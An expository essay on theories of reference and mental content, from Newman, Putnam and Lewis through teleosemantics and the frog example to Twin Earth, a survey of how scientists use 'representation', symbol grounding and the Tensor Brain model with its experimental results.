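Newman (1928) defined structure precisely in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. Two systems have the same structure if one can pair off their members so that a relation holds between members of the first system exactly when the corresponding relation holds between their partners in the second. For example, a group of people, some of whom know each other, has the same structure as a diagram with a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances. The dots need not resemble the people.

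On Russell's view, we learn from physics only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure. Newman replied that any collection with the right number of things has a relation with that structure. In the three-object world, ownership has a simple structure, since it holds between one object and a second and in no other case. Logicians count any set of ordered pairs as a relation, so six relations have that structure, one for each way of choosing a first object and then another. All six would exist even if nobody owned anything, or if the three objects were stones, so we learn almost nothing from the claim that some relation has this structure.

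Newman showed that his objection holds even if arbitrary sets of pairs don't count as real relations, because real but trivial relations would serve equally well. For example, once the objects have labels, two of them can be related by having labels from different alphabets. Russell would then have to say that physics describes an *important* relation. But if people know only which things these relations connect, they can't judge which relations are important. Importance would have to be a basic and unanalysable feature of the world, which Newman thought absurd. He concluded that people must know at least one relation directly, something like causal closeness between events. Russell accepted the objection.

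Putnam's theories have words like "ownedBy" where Russell had only "some relation", but the difference is small if nothing outside the theory fixes what those words mean.

### Causes, and "just more theory"

Causation is the obvious candidate for an outside constraint. Perhaps "Sparky" names the dog because the causal chain that led the agent to use the name began with the dog, not the man.

Putnam replied that a causal theory of reference is "just more theory". To illustrate this in the toy model, we can add the word "Sparky" to the domain as a fourth object, and add a predicate "causes", whose set is {⟨dog, word⟩} because the dog causes the agent's use of the word. If we then shuffle the other three objects as before and leave the word where it is, the set for "causes" becomes {⟨man, word⟩}. The statement "Sparky causes the use of the word 'Sparky'" is now about the man and the word, and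 it is still true. So an agent can add the causal theory to its other beliefs, and the shuffled interpretation makes the theory true as well.

Lewis replied that Putnam had misunderstood what a constraint is. An interpretation is required to fit the causal facts, not to make the causal theory come out true. The shuffled interpretation assigns "Sparky" to the man, but the man did not cause the agent to use the name, so the interpretation fails. Causal facts could constrain reference whatever anyone means by "cause", just as a dam holds back a river whatever anyone means by "dam".

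Putnam could still ask which relation Lewis means by "causal". Lewis admitted that a sceptic can repeat this challenge forever and that nobody can win the debate on the sceptic's terms. But he thought an account of reference could be true even if its defenders couldn't win that debate.

The retort is much stronger against people who think that speakers decide how their words refer. Such a decision would be something they say or think, so it would need an interpretation too. Putnam insisted that "we interpret our languages or nothing does". Lewis concluded that speakers alone do not settle what they refer to, or even what settles it. Lewis's position seems better, because a causal chain between a dog and a name can exist without anyone having stipulated that it should count. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *the incoherence of metaphysical realism*, Putnam had earlier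 held that causality anchors language to reality. He later gave up the anti-realism he had drawn from the argument. He still did not think the argument contained a mistake, but he had come to reject some of its assumptions.

Lewis's distinction shows only that a causal constraint could work. A theory of content must still specify the right cause.

### Natural properties

Lewis preferred a constraint on the referents themselves. Most sets of things are arbitrary, but a few have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences in nature. Lewis called these sets eligible, meaning fit for words to refer to. Eligibility comes in degrees. The set of silver things is more eligible than the set of metal things, which is more eligible than the set of green things. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined by then. The set of grue things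 is less eligible than the set of green things, but still far more eligible than a random set.

The properties most eligible as referents are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more eligible the shorter their definitions in terms of these. A definition of cats or pencils would be long, and a definition of a random collection of things would be far longer. Lewis held that the correct interpretation best balances the eligibility of referents with the truth of people's beliefs. On this view, an agent can have false beliefs, because an interpretation that makes them all true may require very arbitrary referents.

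This does badly in the toy model only because the model is so small. After the shuffle, "Dog" applies to the man, and men are as natural a kind as dogs. If Jack works for Mary, even the new set for "ownedBy" matches a familiar relation. In the real world, a typical shuffle would make "dog" apply to a mix of people, stones and stars with nothing in common.

Eligibility can't always settle what a name refers to. Suppose that the lookalike across the road also belongs to Jack and is just like Sparky in every respect that the language can describe. If we reinterpret the language by swapping the two dogs, every predicate still applies to the same things, but "Sparky" now refers to the lookalike. The two dogs are equally natural, so eligibility can't decide between them. Causes can, if only one of the dogs led the agent to use the name. If the language includes the word "causes", eligibility also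 counts against the swap, because "causes" would then refer to a less natural relation, one just like causation except that the two dogs have changed places. Lewis's full position is close to this combination of causation and eligibility, since he favoured identifying referents by descriptions in largely causal terms and relied on eligibility to secure the interpretation of those descriptions.

Lewis's view depends on a claim about the world, that classes are real and that some are natural and others arbitrary. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls this claim "anti-nominalism". Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that physicists claim to discover exactly such properties, so people who take physics at face value should have no objection.

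Lewis's view is very close to the one that Newman had dismissed as absurd. Newman objected that nobody could tell which relations are important, but eligibility could constrain reference even if nobody knew the ranking. A more serious worry is that many words don't stand for anything natural. Ownership, for example, depends on laws and customs, and nobody has spelled out its definition in terms of mass and charge. It is reasonable to guess that this definition would be shorter than those of all the rival interpretations, but nobody has shown this. Lewis also allowed that some indeterminacy would remain. He thought that undetached rabbit parts, W. V. Quine's alternative referent for a word that seems to mean "rabbit", might be only slightly less eligible than rabbits.

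### Do sentences have truth conditions at all?

All this assumes that sentences have truth conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Paul Pietroski deny this. They are *internalists*, who explain meaning by what goes on in speakers' minds. In their view, a sentence's meaning constrains how people can use it, but only a particular use of the sentence can be true or false. Pietroski proposes that meanings help speakers assemble concepts.

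Chomsky doubted that any one thing in the world fits everything people say with a name like "London". They can describe London as polluted or unhappy, and say that it could be destroyed and rebuilt further up the Thames and still be London. "Munich lies on the Isar and has elected a new mayor" raises the same difficulty, because the first part describes a stretch of land and the second describes something people did. A model must assign "Munich" a single object that belongs both to the set of things that lie on the Isar and to the set of things that have elected a new mayor. Treating the name as ambiguous doesn't help, because it occurs only once.

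The mathematics of truth-conditional semantics allows a domain to include a city that has both a location and an electorate. But *Models of Language* (Andrade-Lotero, 2012) argues that formal semantics assumes objects are determinate before anyone uses signs for them, which is plausible for rocks and snow but not for universities and money, which people's actions partly create. If semanticists add an object whenever ordinary talk seems to need one, their models will still yield truth values but will no longer explain how talk depends on an independent world. The objection is serious, but it doesn't make facts about universities or money subjective. Ownership also exists only because people have certain practices, yet an agent who hasn't heard about the sale is still wrong about who owns Sparky.

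Philosophers similarly disagree about whether a theory of truth can account for context. Lewis made truth depend on the time, the speaker and other features of context, and he admitted that the theory would be inadequate if it left out a necessary feature. Internalists doubt that any fixed list of features is long enough. Tarski gives them some support, since he guessed that an exactly specified language as close as possible to everyday speech would be inconsistent.

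*Language and scientific explanation* (Asoulin, 2020) suggests that the two camps are mostly pursuing different projects. Internalists look for the mental mechanisms that let people produce and understand meaningful speech, while their opponents describe how to interpret expressions. This explains much, but not all, of the misunderstanding between them. Asoulin also quotes a textbook by the linguist Paul Portner, which states that "all there is to the meaning of a sentence is its truth-conditions", a claim that contradicts Chomsky's and Pietroski's views.

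Internalists still have to explain what makes a statement true. If Jack tells Mary that he owns Sparky, she can check the sale papers to find out whether what he told her is true. If the sentence has no truth condition, then the assertion or the thought it expresses must have one.

Fodor, whom Tresp and colleagues list beside Montague, took roughly that route. Montague interpreted English expressions directly, whereas Fodor went by way of Mentalese. In 1963 Fodor and Jerrold Katz published the paper that introduced semantic markers, the kind of theory Lewis later attacked. Lewis's complaint also applies to Fodor's first step, from English to Mentalese, because that step by itself is only a translation. Fodor's account therefore depends on the second step, from Mentalese to the world. The permutation argument applies there too, since one can shuffle the referents of mental symbols just as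 easily as those of words. Lewis thought it better to start with thoughts and then explain language, but he warned that this would "relocate, rather than avoid, the problem".

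## What makes an internal state about one thing rather than another?

A theory of content must explain which of a thought's many causes the thought is about, a question that Lewis's answer to Putnam left open. "%" means *percent* because people agree to use it that way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls such meaning derived. Thoughts presumably don't get their content from such agreement, since infants seem to represent things before they understand any language. Most theories of content therefore appeal to facts that don't involve meaning, such as causes or evolutionary history.

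Theories of what internal states are about also have to allow for thoughts that are false. Thoughts differ in this way from natural signs, such as smoke as a sign of fire. Smoke can't be false, because if there was no fire, then it wasn't a sign of one.

### The frog

Philosophers often test these theories using the example of a frog. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move, but will leap at any object that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one, including a dangled bit of meat.

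Lettvin and colleagues recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve while using magnets to move objects in front of the frog's eye. One group of fibres responded to small dark objects but not to the straight edge of a large one. If such a fibre covered a patch about 7 degrees wide, a dark square 8 degrees wide produced no response when it entered edge first and a good response when it entered corner first. Waving a colour photograph of flowers and grass produced no response, but a fly-sized object moving across the photograph produced an excellent one. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the response disappeared. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

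The fibres are only an early stage in the process that makes the frog snap, but philosophers simplify that process to one internal state, R. A small dark moving thing in view causes R, and R causes the frog to snap. R might represent a fly, food, a small dark moving thing or a pattern of light on the retina. The difference matters when someone flicks a pellet past the frog. The frog has made a mistake if R represents a fly or food, but if R represents a small dark moving thing, R is correct and the frog is merely unlucky.

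### Causes and the disjunction problem

Resemblance can't be what makes R about a fly. The philosopher Dennis Stampe pointed out in 1977 that a photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy. The photograph is of Judy rather than Trudy because Judy was in front of the camera. Causal theories apply the same reasoning to thoughts.

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents an F if and only if an F always causes it. But pellets also cause R, so R can't represent flies. At best it represents "fly or pellet", and then the frog isn't wrong about the pellet. Anything else that could cause R by mistake would likewise count as something R correctly represents. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, after the logician's term for an "or" statement. It also affects people, since a fox in poor light, a dose of LSD or the question "What kind of animal is Fido?"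 can each cause a thought of a dog.

One solution is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions. A tree's rings show its age if the weather has been normal each year, and a thought might similarly represent whatever causes it when the light is good and the thinker is sober. This excludes LSD and the distant fox as causes. It doesn't exclude the image on the retina, because even in good light a dog causes a thought only through that image. It doesn't resolve the frog case either, because frogs snap at pellets in good light too.

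In Fred Dretske's information-based account, a state *indicates* a condition only if the condition holds and has a probability of 1, given the state and certain background conditions. So a state can't indicate something false. To explain how a state can still represent something false, Dretske proposed that it represents what it has the *function* of indicating, since a state can fail to perform its function.

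He saw a difficulty in this himself, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards the oxygen-poor mud they need to survive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-poor water, they have misrepresented where it is, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Both descriptions seem acceptable, because the bacteria detect oxygen-poor water only by detecting the field.

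Dretske's 1986 solution was to require learning. An animal that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing represents that thing, because no fixed list of signals could be what it represents instead. A frog with one inborn way of detecting prey would not represent anything definite. This requirement seems too strict, since it also implies that inborn perceptual systems in humans cannot make errors. Dretske later appears to have stopped requiring learning for content in general.

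Fodor's own theory, which doesn't use functions, starts from what he called robustness. Lancaster University's *Fodor* describes this as the way a symbol can mean *cow* even though other things sometimes cause it. Suppose a horse on a dark night makes someone think of a cow. Horses have this effect only because cows do. If cows stopped causing the thought, horses would stop too, but better eyesight could break the connection with horses and leave the one with cows intact. Fodor called this relation *asymmetric dependence*, and he held that the thought is about whichever cause the others depend on.

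In the frog's case, flies and pellets both cause R because they are small, dark and moving. If such things stopped causing R, flies would stop causing it too. If flies became large and pale, they would no longer cause R, but small dark moving things still would. So R represents small dark moving things.

The dependence Fodor describes probably does not always run the right way. A child may learn about cows entirely from picture books, so that real cows cause the thought only because pictures did first. Fodor could reply that only the present dependence matters, not the order of learning. He would still have to explain why the dependence exists. The obvious explanation is that horses cause the thought because people mistake them for cows, but this already assumes that the thought is about cows.

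### What the state is for

Teleological theories, also called teleosemantics, explain content by biological function. Most define a trait's function as whatever its past instances did that led natural selection to preserve it. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood, so a trait can have a function it fails to perform. Learning can also create functions.

Ruth Millikan treats a representation as a message between a *producer* and a *consumer* that evolution or learning has adapted to each other. A beaver that senses danger splashes its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors survive when there was danger at the time and place of the splash, so the splash represents danger there and then. An unreliable signal can still represent danger if it coincided with danger often enough for diving to be useful.

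The frog's visual system is the producer of R, and the mechanism that controls its tongue is the consumer. That mechanism exists because it fed the frog's ancestors, and it fed them when R coincided with food. For Millikan, R therefore represents food at a certain place and time, and R is false when a pellet triggers it. Her theory also rules out the pattern of light on the retina as what R represents, because light doesn't feed a frog.

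Critics objected that Millikan's theory makes the content too specific. An infected fly wouldn't have helped the frog's ancestors, and neither would a healthy fly beside a hungry crow, so on her theory R should represent uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan replied that the frog's eye receives no signals that carry such detailed information. This reply is a little awkward for her, because a small dark moving shape is presumably a fairly good sign of uninfected food.

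Karen Neander argued that nothing can be selected for a sensitivity it never had. The frog's visual system doesn't respond to nutritional value, so selection can only have favoured its response to small, dark, moving things, and R represents those. Neander added a condition to exclude the retinal image as what R represents. If a system was selected for responding to an object by responding to the light from it, the system represents the object and not the light. Mistakes are still possible, as when a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

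Paul Pietroski invented a case that separates the two theories more sharply. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy that state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from them. The brain state represents red in Neander's theory, but in Millikan's it represents the absence of snorf, even if no living kimu could recognise one. Millikan accepts this result, but it is hard to believe, since a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag.

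Neander's view also fits the research on frogs better. Lettvin and colleagues explained the fibres' responses by curvature, size and movement against the background, without reference to nutrition. If anything, their results suggest a more precise content than "small, dark and moving". But any explanation of why frogs have this visual system must mention food, and Millikan's theory seems better suited to that question.

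In David Papineau's theory, a desire's content is the effect that selection favoured it for producing, and a belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. If a desire for food and a certain belief lead someone to go to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. Success also depends on many other beliefs and on conditions such as gravity, so no single belief guarantees it. Papineau used to doubt that the internal states of animals without beliefs and desires had determinate content, but in 2016 he extended his theory to these animals. On the extended theory, R represents whatever condition ensures that the snap does its specific job, and that condition is probably the presence of food.

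These disagreements come partly from the idea of function. Suppose a change in an antelope's haemoglobin improves its oxygen uptake, which lets it graze on higher ground, eat better and leave more offspring. Natural selection favoured the change for all these effects. The frog's visual system likewise helped its ancestors detect small dark things, catch them, digest them and reproduce. Nicholas Agar includes several of these stages in the content, so R represents small, dark, moving food. Manolo Martínez chooses the natural kind that explains why these properties occur together, which is roughly flies. Daniel Dennett sees no harm in leaving the content indeterminate. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that no existing account solves the problem and proposes another version of teleosemantics.

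### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp came together by coincidence to form an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, would talk to Davidson's friends, and they would notice nothing unusual. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so according to standard teleosemantics none of his states has a function, and therefore none is about anything. The same would be true of a frog formed this way, even if it regularly caught flies.

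*Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey in which philosophers sympathetic to naturalism gave the Swampman objection as their most important reason for not adopting teleosemantics. Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition that Swampman could have thoughts without a history is mistaken. People in 1700 could have imagined water without H2O, but water is H2O, so they would have been imagining something impossible. Similarly, a history may be essential to thoughts even if this isn't obvious. Papineau instead restricts the theory to the actual world, where there are no Swampmen, but this seems to give up the aim of explaining what content is.

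Bence Nanay avoids the problem by defining function without reference to history. For him, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's states can then have content, though critics have heavily attacked this definition.

The comparison with water is a reasonable defence if the only objection is that Swampman seems to think, but consciousness makes that defence harder to maintain. Many philosophers believe that a physical copy of Davidson would have the same experiences as Davidson. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that already looks like a state with content.

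### What the state does in reasoning

Functional-role theories, which Gilbert Harman and Ned Block defended, explain a state's content by what the state does in an agent's thinking. A belief's role includes the perceptions that cause it, the conclusions it leads to and the actions it helps produce. This approach works well for "and", which had no obvious referent in Ogden and Richards's triangle. A thought has the form "p and q" if the thinker is disposed to infer p from it, infer q from it, and infer it from p together with q.

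Harman included connections with the outside world in a state's role. Block counted only what happens inside the agent, so he needed to add a separate factor to connect the state with the world. An inner role can't determine what a state refers to by itself, because the agent's inferences stay the same if we shuffle what its symbols refer to, as in Putnam's argument. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, accordingly treats functional, social and causal grounding separately when he asks whether language models understand text.

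Something in view causes the frog's internal state R, which makes the frog snap and probably leads to no further conclusions. A person who believes that something is a fly can infer that it is an insect, and a person who believes that it is food can infer that it is safe to eat. If the frog infers neither, R's inner role gives no reason to translate it as "fly" rather than "food".

Human beliefs have the opposite problem of having too many connections. Suppose Mary infers from "Sparky is a dog" that Sparky might carry rabies, and Jack doesn't. If every inference affects content, Mary and Jack have different concepts of a dog and can't strictly agree or disagree about dogs. This consequence is known as *holism*. A functional-role theorist can avoid it by counting only some inferences, but W. V. Quine cast doubt on any principled line between inferences that belong to a word's meaning and those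 that merely reflect beliefs about the world. Another option is to say that Mary's and Jack's concepts are similar enough. This is plausible in everyday life, but measuring how similar two roles are apparently requires matching up some of their parts first.

### Maps and conceptual spaces

A map of Munich represents the city because the arrangement of its marks corresponds to the arrangement of the streets. Robert Cummins argued that mental representation depends on shared structure of this kind. He distinguished a representation's content from its *target*, the thing the system uses it to represent on a given occasion. A tourist who uses a map of Munich to find her way around Vienna makes an error, but the map's content stays the same.

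Newman showed, against Russell, that structure alone is too easy to match, so most structural theories also require the system to use the correspondence between its states and the world. The structural part of Millikan's theory includes this requirement. Bar-On notes in *Ruth Millikan/Beyond Concepts* that Millikan adopts the definition of a representation as a "functioning homomorphism", a structure-preserving mapping that an organism uses to guide what it does. For example, the length and direction of one part of a honeybee's waggle dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, and other bees use this correspondence to find it.

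Nicholas Shea's theory allows more than one kind of useful relation. An internal state may correlate with something in the world, or a set of states may share a structure with it. The system must use the relation to produce a *robust* outcome, one that occurs in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Usually, natural selection, learning or a contribution to the organism's survival must also have stabilised the outcome. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet the robustness requirement, but it just meets it if it also closes them when the light changes. Some critics think this requirement is too weak. Shea's way of determining content resembles Millikan's, so on his theory R probably represents food.

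Correspondence is better at explaining where the frog takes its prey to be than what kind of thing it takes the prey to be. The frog's eye is connected to its brain so that neighbouring places in the scene activate neighbouring places in the brain. R's position in this arrangement corresponds to a direction in front of the frog, but the arrangement doesn't distinguish a fly from a pellet in the same direction.

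Peter Gärdenfors uses structure differently, to describe concepts. A *conceptual space* has a dimension for each quality in which things can differ, such as hue, saturation and brightness for colours, and the distance between two points measures how dissimilar they are. He proposes that natural concepts correspond to convex regions. A region is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. On this proposal, any shade between two shades of red is also red.

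One way to obtain such regions is to assign each point to the nearest typical example. Suppose a frog's space has two dimensions, apparent size in degrees and speed in degrees per second. Typical prey is at (1, 10) and a typical enemy at (15, 10). An object at (3, 10) is 2 units from the prey and 12 from the enemy, so the frog treats it as prey. A pellet at (1, 10) is also in the prey region. This describes well how an animal might sort things, but Gärdenfors needs some further connection between the space and the world to explain why the first dimension concerns size.

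### Twin Earth

In 1975 Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes like water but isn't H2O. Oscar lives on Earth in 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water, and his duplicate lives on Twin Earth. The two are alike inside, if we ignore the water in their bodies. Yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O, while his duplicate's refers to XYZ.

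Tyler Burge and others extended Putnam's argument from words to thoughts. Oscar's belief that there is water in the glass is true only if the glass contains H2O, and his duplicate's corresponding belief is true only if the glass contains XYZ. Burge also imagined a man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. If he had grown up with the same body in a community that used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, he would have had a different belief, which could have been true.

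Philosophers call content *wide* if it depends on a thinker's surroundings or history, and *narrow* if any two inner duplicates must share it. Causal and teleological theories mostly concern wide content, while Block's inner role is narrow. The frog's content is wide on some theories but not others. Suppose the small dark moving things in a distant pond are nutritious robots, and a frog there is an inner duplicate of ours with a similar evolutionary history. On Millikan's theory, R represents food in both ponds. On Neander's, it represents a small dark moving thing in both. On Martínez's, it represents flies in our frog's pond and robots in the distant one.

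Narrow content would be useful for explaining behaviour. Oscar and his duplicate both reach for the glass when they are thirsty, and it seems odd to give two different psychological explanations for the same movement when their brains are the same. But we can give their beliefs truth conditions only by considering where they live, so we need wide content to explain why those beliefs are true and how they can inform other people about a lake.

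Narrow content is hard to specify. In 1987 Fodor described it as a function from surroundings to wide contents, so that the state Oscar shares with his duplicate is about H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. This function is well defined, but it is not something either man believes. Any attempt to put the narrow content into words, perhaps as "the drinkable liquid around here", uses words that themselves have wide contents. Fodor gave up narrow content in the 1990s.

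Even without a complete theory of narrow content, it seems sensible to use an agent's internal state to predict its behaviour, and to consider what its symbols refer to when judging whether it succeeds. Two agents could be alike inside even though one learned "Sparky" from Jack's dog and the other from the lookalike across the road. Their shared internal state is enough to predict which gate each will walk to, but not to determine whether each has found the right dog.

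### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan argues that scientists don't need a theory to settle such cases. On her view, a computational explanation specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes and the physical states that compute it. In early vision, for example, some cells may compute how sharply brightness changes across an image. Scientists call them edge detectors because, in the animal's usual surroundings, sharp changes mostly occur at the edges of objects. Egan regards this description as a *gloss* that helps scientists see how the computation serves the animal. In unusual surroundings, the cells could compute the same function without detecting edges.

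By this standard, a physiologist can say that R represents a small dark moving thing and an ecologist can say that it represents food, and neither has missed a fact. This would explain why decades of argument about the frog have not led to agreement. Shea, by contrast, maintains that content helps explain why behaviour succeeds, though Egan has questioned how useful such explanations are. Egan's view is persuasive for frogs and edge detectors. It is harder to apply to everyone's thoughts, because a gloss is itself a scientist's thought, which must get its content from somewhere.

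Other philosophers are undecided about the whole project of naturalising content. In the comments on Gualtiero's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, one reader was inclined to agree that every attempt had failed, but thought the same was true of philosophical theories in general.

### How researchers use "representation"

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) tested how precisely researchers apply the word "representation". They sent 14,338 recruitment emails and advertised the survey online, and 736 people completed it. They analyzed responses from neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

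Participants read about imaginary experiments in which part of a brain responded to pictures, mainly of faces. They rated six descriptions of the response on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three of the descriptions ("represents", "is about" and "identifies") implied that the response was about the picture. "Responds to" and "processes" were causal, and "carries information about" was informational. Favela and Machery set a strict significance threshold of 0.005.

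- In the first study, the response came either from one neuron or from a whole brain area. This made almost no difference to the ratings.
- In the second, the area responded either to faces alone or to faces and houses. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when it responded only to faces (p < 0.001). The effect on neuroscientists was not significant (p = 0.059).
- In the third, some participants learned that the area was part of a larger network for recognising faces. There was no evidence that this affected their use of "represents".
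- In the fourth, an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were on average unwilling to call this an error. Philosophers were less unwilling.

In the first three studies, the choice of description accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the ratings. Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted the causal and informational descriptions, but their average answer for "represents" was close to "neither agree nor disagree". The answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposed camps. Yet a very large majority of participants agreed that cognition involves representations.

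Favela and Machery tentatively conclude that the concept of representation is imprecise and may need to be reformed or even eliminated. Richmond (2023), in a commentary on their article, calls this conclusion premature, because a concept can be useful in science without separating brain activity that is a representation from brain activity that is not. The short descriptions may also have given participants too little information, and a neuroscientist could reasonably regard one odd response to a house as noise. Still, philosophers since Fodor have treated the possibility of error as essential to representation, and the fourth result suggests that many of the scientists who study representations do not apply that test.

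The theories differ most clearly over what R represents and whether a pellet makes it false.

| Theory | What determines the content | What R represents | Does a pellet make R false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Whatever causes R | A fly, a pellet or any other cause | Never |
| Dretske (1986) | What R has the function of indicating | Nothing definite without the right kind of learning | No clear answer |
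| Fodor | The cause that the other causes depend on | A small dark moving thing | No |
| Millikan | What the consumer needed in order to do its job | Food | Yes |
| Papineau (2016) | What ensures that the snap does its specific job | Probably food | Probably |
| Neander | What the visual system was selected for responding to | A small dark moving thing | No |
| Agar | All the properties that explain the selection | Small, dark, moving food | Yes |
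| Martínez | The natural kind behind those properties | A fly | Yes |
| Functional role (Block's inner role) | R's causes and effects inside the frog | Nothing as specific as a fly or food | No clear answer |
| Cummins | Shared structure | A direction, but no particular kind of thing | No clear answer |
| Gärdenfors | A region in the frog's conceptual space | Anything the frog sorts as prey | No |
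| Shea | A relation that helps explain successful behaviour | Probably food | Probably |
| Egan | The purpose of the scientist's explanation | Food or a small dark moving thing, as the purpose requires | Depends on the description |

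## How could a brain tie symbols to perception?

Stevan Harnad illustrated the symbol grounding problem by imagining someone who tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up one string of characters only leads the learner to more strings of characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. An archaeologist who deciphers an ancient script has an easier task, because she already speaks a language.

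Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from perception. He proposed that an agent keeps inner copies of what its senses take in, learns to detect the features that distinguish one category from another, and names each category it can detect. It can then combine the names. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra the first time they see one.

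A theory of content specifies which facts make a symbol stand for horses. Harnad wanted a mechanism that connects the symbol to horses, and he suggested using neural networks to learn the features. The Tensor Brain is a detailed attempt to build one.

### From a picture to a label and back

The Tensor Brain has two main layers. The *index layer* has one unit for each concept, predicate and remembered episode, such as Sparky, Dog, ownedBy or a particular afternoon in the park. The *representation layer* has 4,096 units in the experiments, and all the symbols share them. According to Tresp and Li, some of these units may respond to a concrete feature such as the colour red, while others respond to abstract factors.

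The weights in a symbol's embedding connect its index unit to the representation layer. The model uses the same weights in both directions, from perception to the label and from the label back to perception. Connections in the brain often run both ways but are not usually symmetrical. When Tresp and colleagues let the weights differ between the two directions, performance fell by only about 1%.

The model labels something in a picture in four steps:

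1. A vision network turns the picture, or one region of it, into a list of numbers and adds them to the inputs of the representation units.
2. Each representation unit *i* turns its total input qᵢ into an activation γᵢ between 0 and 1.
3. Each index unit *k* multiplies these activations by the weights in its embedding and adds up the results, together with a constant a₀ₖ. A formula called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities.
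4. The model selects one label and adds its embedding to the inputs of the representation units.

In the version that Tresp and Li give, the softmax formula is:

P(k) = exp(a₀ₖ + Σᵢ aᵢₖγᵢ) / Σₘ exp(a₀ₘ + Σᵢ aᵢₘγᵢ)

Here aᵢₖ is the weight between representation unit *i* and index unit *k*, and *m* runs over all competing labels, such as all classes or all colours. The exponential function makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

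Suppose there are only two representation units and three labels, Dog, Cat and Bench. The first unit is more active for animals than for furniture, and the second is more active for dogs than for cats. A picture gives the units inputs of 2 and 1, so their activations are 0.88 and 0.73. Dog's score is −2 + (2 × 0.88) + (2 × 0.73) = 1.22.

| Label | Embedding | Constant | Score | Probability | Probability after the model selects Dog | Probability after the model selects Cat |
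|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 2) | −2 | 1.22 | 65% | 82% | 27% |
| Cat | (2, −2) | 0 | 0.30 | 26% | 13% | 67% |
| Bench | (−2, 0) | 1 | −0.76 | 9% | 5% | 6% |

If the model selects Dog, it adds Dog's embedding to the inputs, which become 4 and 3. Later labels depend on this choice, so the model is likely to add labels it has learned to associate with dogs. If it selects Cat, the inputs become 4 and −1, and the same picture leads to different later labels.

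The downward direction also works without a picture. If the model activates Dog by itself, both inputs are 2 and both activations are 0.88. This is close to the state the picture produced, and in this sense the symbol re-creates a perception. Tresp and colleagues suggest that the activity could continue back into earlier visual areas, which they call *embodiment*. Tresp and Li add that this reconstruction is usually much less detailed than seeing the thing.

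Selecting Dog in the example raises its probability from 65% to 82%, although the picture contains no new evidence. This is a risk because a wrong guess would gain support in the same way. To address it, Tresp and Li let the model label a scene several times, perhaps labelling a black animal Sparky in one round and a puma in another. The model can also add an average of all the label embeddings, weighted by the labels' probabilities, instead of selecting one label. In the example, this adds 1.64 and 0.79 to the two inputs. This method is fast but doesn't produce a symbol.

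To produce a triple about a relationship, the model processes the whole scene, then the subject, then the object, and finally a region containing both, from which it derives the predicate. The representation layer can hold the sum of two embeddings but not the two separately, and the sum doesn't depend on their order. A third layer, the *dynamic context layer*, therefore carries information from one region to the next and transforms it on the way. This lets the model distinguish (Sparky, ownedBy, Jack) from (Jack, ownedBy, Sparky).

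### What the experiments found

Tresp and colleagues tested the model on a public collection of 5,000 photographs, using 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The training photographs contain 26,430 marked objects from 100 classes, and each object received its own index. The researchers added broader classes from a dictionary-like database, so that a dog is also a mammal and a living being, and used existing classifiers to add colours and activities. They also labelled each object "young" or "old" at random, so its appearance gave no clue to the right answer.

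They then made a second collection whose test photographs contain objects the model has already been shown. The table compares a version of the model that only passes activity upward with one that selects the individual object and feeds its embedding back.

| Accuracy | New objects, upward only | New objects, with feedback | Familiar objects, upward only | Familiar objects, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
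| Class, such as Dog | 81.30% | 80.91% | 90.87% | 96.47% |
| Young or old | 50.60% | 47.88% | 76.54% | 94.58% |
| Average over all labels | 77.97% | 77.26% | 89.56% | 95.93% |

Feedback helped considerably with familiar objects but not with new ones. Because the labels were random, the model can do no better than chance on an object it has never encountered, but if it recognises the individual, it can recall the label it learned. This shows reasonably well why an agent needs a symbol for Sparky as well as one for Dog.

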